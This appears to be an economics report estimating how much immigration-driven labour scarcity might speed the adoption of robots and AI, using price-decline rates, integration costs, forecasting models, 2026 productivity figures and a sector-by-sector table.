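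Humanoid robots are getting cheaper much faster. The Chinese company Unitree sold its humanoids for an average of about $85,000 in 2023 and $25,000 in 2025, according to Robotics and Automation News. At that rate, a 5% wage rise would make humanoids worth buying about a month sooner. Some of the price drop may be due to buyers choosing smaller models. Hotels are waiting for humanoids to improve more than for their price to fall.

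### How fast AI is getting cheaper

Inference means running a trained model. AI companies usually charge for it by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. The price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a job, because newer models often use many more tokens to solve a problem. Researchers therefore try to measure the price of reaching a fixed level of performance.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the cost of reaching a given score with AI on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and October 2025. On the science test, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

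Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the same rough range in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). For example, it compares two models that each solved about 27% of a set of hard mathematics problems. The first, in April 2025, used 43 million tokens. The second, in December, used only 5 million, and although each token was more expensive, the total cost was about two thirds lower. An older Epoch AI estimate put the yearly decline between 9-fold and 900-fold, depending on the test, but it didn't count the extra tokens that newer models use.

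These studies follow the cheapest model that reaches each score. Many firms don't buy the cheapest model, so *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a price index for all the models on sale, much as statisticians do for computers. It uses 4,605 test scores to estimate each model's ability and calculates how the list price of a given level of ability changed. That price fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with an uncertainty range of about 10% to 60%.

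All of that decline came from the release of better models, since existing models' prices hardly changed. Zhu's index did not fall from January to July 2026. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) found a faster decline, about 70% a year from February 2024 to October 2026, in data from a marketplace where software developers can choose among many companies' models. That decline also came from new models rather than price cuts.

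| What gets cheaper | Fall per year | Time gained by a 5% wage rise | Time gained by a 20% wage rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots, 2018–2024 | 3% | 18 months | 5.6 years |
| Unitree's humanoid robots, 2023–2025 | 46% | 4 weeks | 3.5 months |
| AI of a given ability, all models (Zhu) | 40% | 5 weeks | 4 months |
| AI of a given ability, marketplace (Zhang and colleagues) | 70% | 2 weeks | 8 weeks |
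| A given test score, cheapest model (Gundlach and colleagues) | 80–90% | 8–11 days | 4–6 weeks |

The more uncertain AI estimates allow for a larger effect. If prices fell at the slowest rate within Zhu's margin of error, a 5% wage rise would bring adoption forward by more than five months. If prices stopped falling, as Zhu's index did in early 2026, the formula would no longer apply, and only higher wages could make a system that is now too expensive worth buying.

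That pause may not last. Zhu measured list prices, which leave out discounts, and Fortune (2026) reported in September that several measures of AI prices and spending had begun to fall and that AI companies were under pressure to cut prices. Chips are also improving. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more computing each year since 2023. If better chips were the only source of progress and sellers passed on all the savings, a 5% wage rise would bring deployment forward by about six weeks.

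Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that the price of economy AI models halved every 1.1 years and that of mid-range models every 1.55 years, while the prices of companies' best models showed no clear trend. A firm that needs the best model for a job may therefore wait a long time for a lower price, unless next year's economy model is good enough.

Zhu's index also fell in steps, with half of the decline coming in two months, February and September 2025. Suppose the cost of a given ability halves once a year and stays flat in between. A 5% wage rise then changes the automation date for only about one task in 14, where the software was still slightly too expensive after the last price drop. Firms automate those tasks a year sooner and the others at the same time as before. The average gain is still about 26 days, as the formula implies.

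The fastest recorded fall in cost is for AI that operates robots. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) tested general-purpose AI models on short steps of robot tasks. The lowest cost per completed step fell from $2.36 with a model released in July 2026 to $0.38 with one released in September. The fitted trend halves the cost every 23 days, so a 5% wage rise would make the AI cheaper than a worker less than two days sooner. The trend is unlikely to continue for long. Speed also matters, and few employers would accept the slowest model at any price, since it completed only about seven steps an hour.

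### When price isn't what holds firms back

The formula applies only if the machine can do the job and its price is the obstacle. An early 2024 study by Maja Svanberg and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined tasks that software could do by interpreting images. It estimated that only 23% of the wages paid for those tasks went to work that was worth automating at the time. In one example, a small bakery has five bakers who each earn $48,000 and spend 6% of their time checking the quality of ingredients. Software could save the bakery $14,400 a year, much less than the system would cost to build and run. A 5% wage rise would add $720 to the saving.

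Svanberg and colleagues expected firms to automate faster if costs fell quickly or if one company sold the same system to many firms. Both have happened. AI companies now sell general-purpose models that can interpret images, so the bakery wouldn't need its own model. It would still need cameras above the counter, a way to connect them to its other equipment and a baker to act on the warnings.

In office work too, these surrounding costs can determine when employers adopt AI. Suppose an insurer pays clerks $300,000 a year for work that AI could do. The model would cost $10,000 a year, and its price falls tenfold annually. Connecting it to old records, checking its answers and retraining staff would cost $310,000 a year, and that falls by only 3% annually. The insurer would break even in about 14 months. If the clerks' pay rose by 5%, it would break even in about two months, a year sooner.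 If the whole cost fell tenfold annually, the same raise would move the date up by only eight days. When integration costs far more than the model, scarcity has about as much effect on the adoption of AI software as on that of robots.

Some integration costs also recur. On the marketplace that Zhang and colleagues studied, developers stop offering a model after a median of 16 months, so a firm must repeatedly test whether its system works with a replacement. But a firm can easily cancel a subscription or switch models, so it has less reason to wait than a farmer who must rebuild a barn for robots. An employer who doubts that a restriction will last may therefore still try AI software.

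Other obstacles to automation don't shrink when wages rise. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used an AI model to judge whether firms in 124 countries could feasibly automate each of 18,797 tasks. The share of tasks judged feasible ranged from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. Ratings were higher where firms had machinery, digital records and connected systems, and lower where the work depended on local knowledge and trust. Although these are an AI model's judgments, in 19 of 23 countries they predicted firms' actual use of AI better than scores that ignored local conditions. A US home-care agency that keeps its records on paper faces a similar obstacle, which a shortage of aides doesn't remove.

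The quality of AI's work can also be an obstacle. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six leading models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees (*Our latest work*, 2026). Better models may soon meet that standard, but higher wages would not make the current ones good enough.

#### Shortages and managers' attention

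A shortage might matter more when software would already save a company money but nobody has got around to buying it. A company that reviews how it handles invoices every three years would take 18 months, on average, to notice that new software would save money. If a clerk quits and the company can't find another, the manager may look for software that week. The shortage would then bring the purchase forward by an average of 18 months, even if pay never rises.

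There is some evidence that difficulty finding or keeping workers encourages automation. In Germany, additional workers reduced automation patents only in regions where employers had trouble hiring, and apparently not because wages changed. Hemminger, the New York dairy farmer, bought robots partly because he feared losing workers suddenly. Neither case involves AI software. In a 2019 Census Bureau survey of more than 300,000 US firms, automating work that employees had done was one of several reasons firms gave for adopting AI, robots and similar technologies. The survey doesn't show how many of these firms had been unable to hire.

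Shortages also take up managers' time. A restaurant owner who is covering for a missing cook has less time to choose and test software. Michigan State University's survey of dairies found that farms with labor shortages were far more likely to cut production or raise pay than to adopt new technology. Shortages may therefore lead large firms that can spare staff for this work to automate sooner, while small firms postpone it.

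### How forecasting models treat the workforce

Models that forecast the effects of AI usually treat the size of the workforce and the pace of automation as separate inputs. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes an economy on the way to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task people can do. It ranks tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and firms can automate the tasks below a threshold that rises steadily. AI can do all tasks within 20 years in one scenario and within five in another.

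The baseline model fixes the number of workers, and its threshold doesn't depend on them. Labor scarcity therefore can't speed up the arrival of new machines in this model, but it does affect pay. When few tasks can be automated, capital does those tasks, and workers are scarce in the rest and earn high wages. Once the share of tasks that can be automated passes a certain point, workers must compete with machines, and wages fall to what a machine earns.

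If a unit of capital and a unit of labor are equally productive, wages collapse once firms can automate more than K/(K + L) of tasks, where K is the number of units of capital and L the number of units of labor. In a country with four units of capital for each unit of labor, that threshold is 80%. If an immigration restriction cuts the workforce by 5% and capital stays the same, the threshold rises to 80.8%. In the scenario where automation is complete within five years, this increase might delay the collapse by only a few weeks. If capital shrinks in the same proportion because there are fewer workers to use it, there is no delay.

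In GATE, a 2025 model from Epoch AI, the pace of automation depends on investment in chips and AI research, and immigration is not included. A forecaster could add labor scarcity to either model by making firms adopt technology sooner when wages rise. This would require an estimate of how strongly firms respond, which the historical evidence provides only for robots and other machinery.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) forecasts immigration and AI together but treats them as separate forces. In its outlook for 2026 to 2036, CBO (2026) expects the labor supply to grow slowly while productivity rises faster because firms adopt generative AI. CBO assumes that AI adds 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, according to AEI, and that total output grows by 1.8% a year, while the administration expects 3%. Slides from CBO (2026) show productivity growing more slowly after 2030,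 even with AI.

Bove reports that the office expects the administration's immigration policies to leave the country with 5.3 million fewer people in a decade. If about 61% of them would have worked, the same share as among adults today, the country would have over 3 million fewer workers, or about 2% of the labor force. If each would have produced half as much as an average worker, output would be about 1% lower. The 1% gain that the office forecasts from AI by 2036 would roughly offset that loss, but most of the gain would have come without the restrictions.

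The formula gives a rough estimate of how much scarcity could add to the gain from AI. Suppose restrictions raised pay by 5% for all the work that AI can do, which is a generous assumption given that wages barely moved in 2025. By Zhu's estimate, firms would adopt AI about five weeks sooner. Since AI adds 0.1% to output each year, output would be about 0.01% higher than otherwise, or roughly $3 billion a year. If integration costs stretched the five weeks to a year, output would be 0.1% higher, or about $33 billion. Faster adoption would therefore make up 1% to 10% of the output lost with the missing workers.

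### Output per hour in 2026

If immigration restrictions had already caused a surge in automation, output per hour of work should have accelerated. It rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), which is at the low end of the range for the past two years. That is slightly below both the 2.2% growth in the year to the second quarter and the 2.2% average for the current business cycle (BLS, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026).

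Productivity growth in a single quarter is misleading. US output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 but only 1.4% in the second. In manufacturing, where robots are most common, the third-quarter rate was just 0.3% (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026).

The yearly figure is weak evidence against a large effect because it reflects immigration policy along with tariffs, investment in data centers and everything else that changed. Firms also need time to install machines, so a shortage that began in 2025 may not have affected output per hour by late 2026. But losing low-paid workers should raise output per hour even without automation, by about 0.5% if 1% of all hours disappeared and those hours had been half as productive as the average. The lack of any acceleration therefore suggests that neither this effect nor automation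 caused by scarcity has been large so far.

### The likely push in each sector

The table applies the formula and the historical cases to the main sectors that employ immigrants. It assumes that a restriction raises pay in the sector by 5% and that employers expect the rise to last. If employers expect the next government to reverse the restriction, they have less reason to adopt robots. The effect sizes are rough judgments, and the last column rates the confidence in each.

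| Sector | Likely push toward automation | What else firms do | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories | Robots about 8 to 18 months sooner, longer where installation costs dominate | Some move production abroad or make less | Moderate. Evidence from aging countries, Denmark and Germany agrees, but US restrictions have affected factories less than farms and building sites |
| Dairy farms | One to several years sooner for farms near break-even, none for most others | Some farms close or milk fewer cows | Moderate |
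| Weeding and thinning vegetables | Months to a year or two sooner | Growers hire guest workers, which limits the rise in pay | Low |
| Hand-picked fruit and vegetables | Almost none now, but more inventions within a few years | Growers plant less, change crops or hire guest workers | Fairly high for the fall in output, low for the inventions |
| House building | Almost none | Builders complete fewer homes at higher prices | Fairly high for the first few years |
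| Hotels, landscaping and cleaning | Small, mostly for floors and lawns | Firms serve fewer customers | Moderate |
| Nursing homes | Small, mostly monitoring systems | Homes run short of staff or recruit abroad | Low |
| Office work and customer service | Days to weeks sooner, up to a year where integration is the main cost | Firms move work abroad by remote link | Moderate that the push is small, low for its exact size |
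| Programming | Days to weeks sooner | Companies expand offices abroad | Low, because the visa studies predate AI coding tools |
| Designing and installing robots and AI | Probably negative, since fewer engineers make automation slower and more expensive | Companies hire engineers abroad | Moderate for the direction, low for the size |
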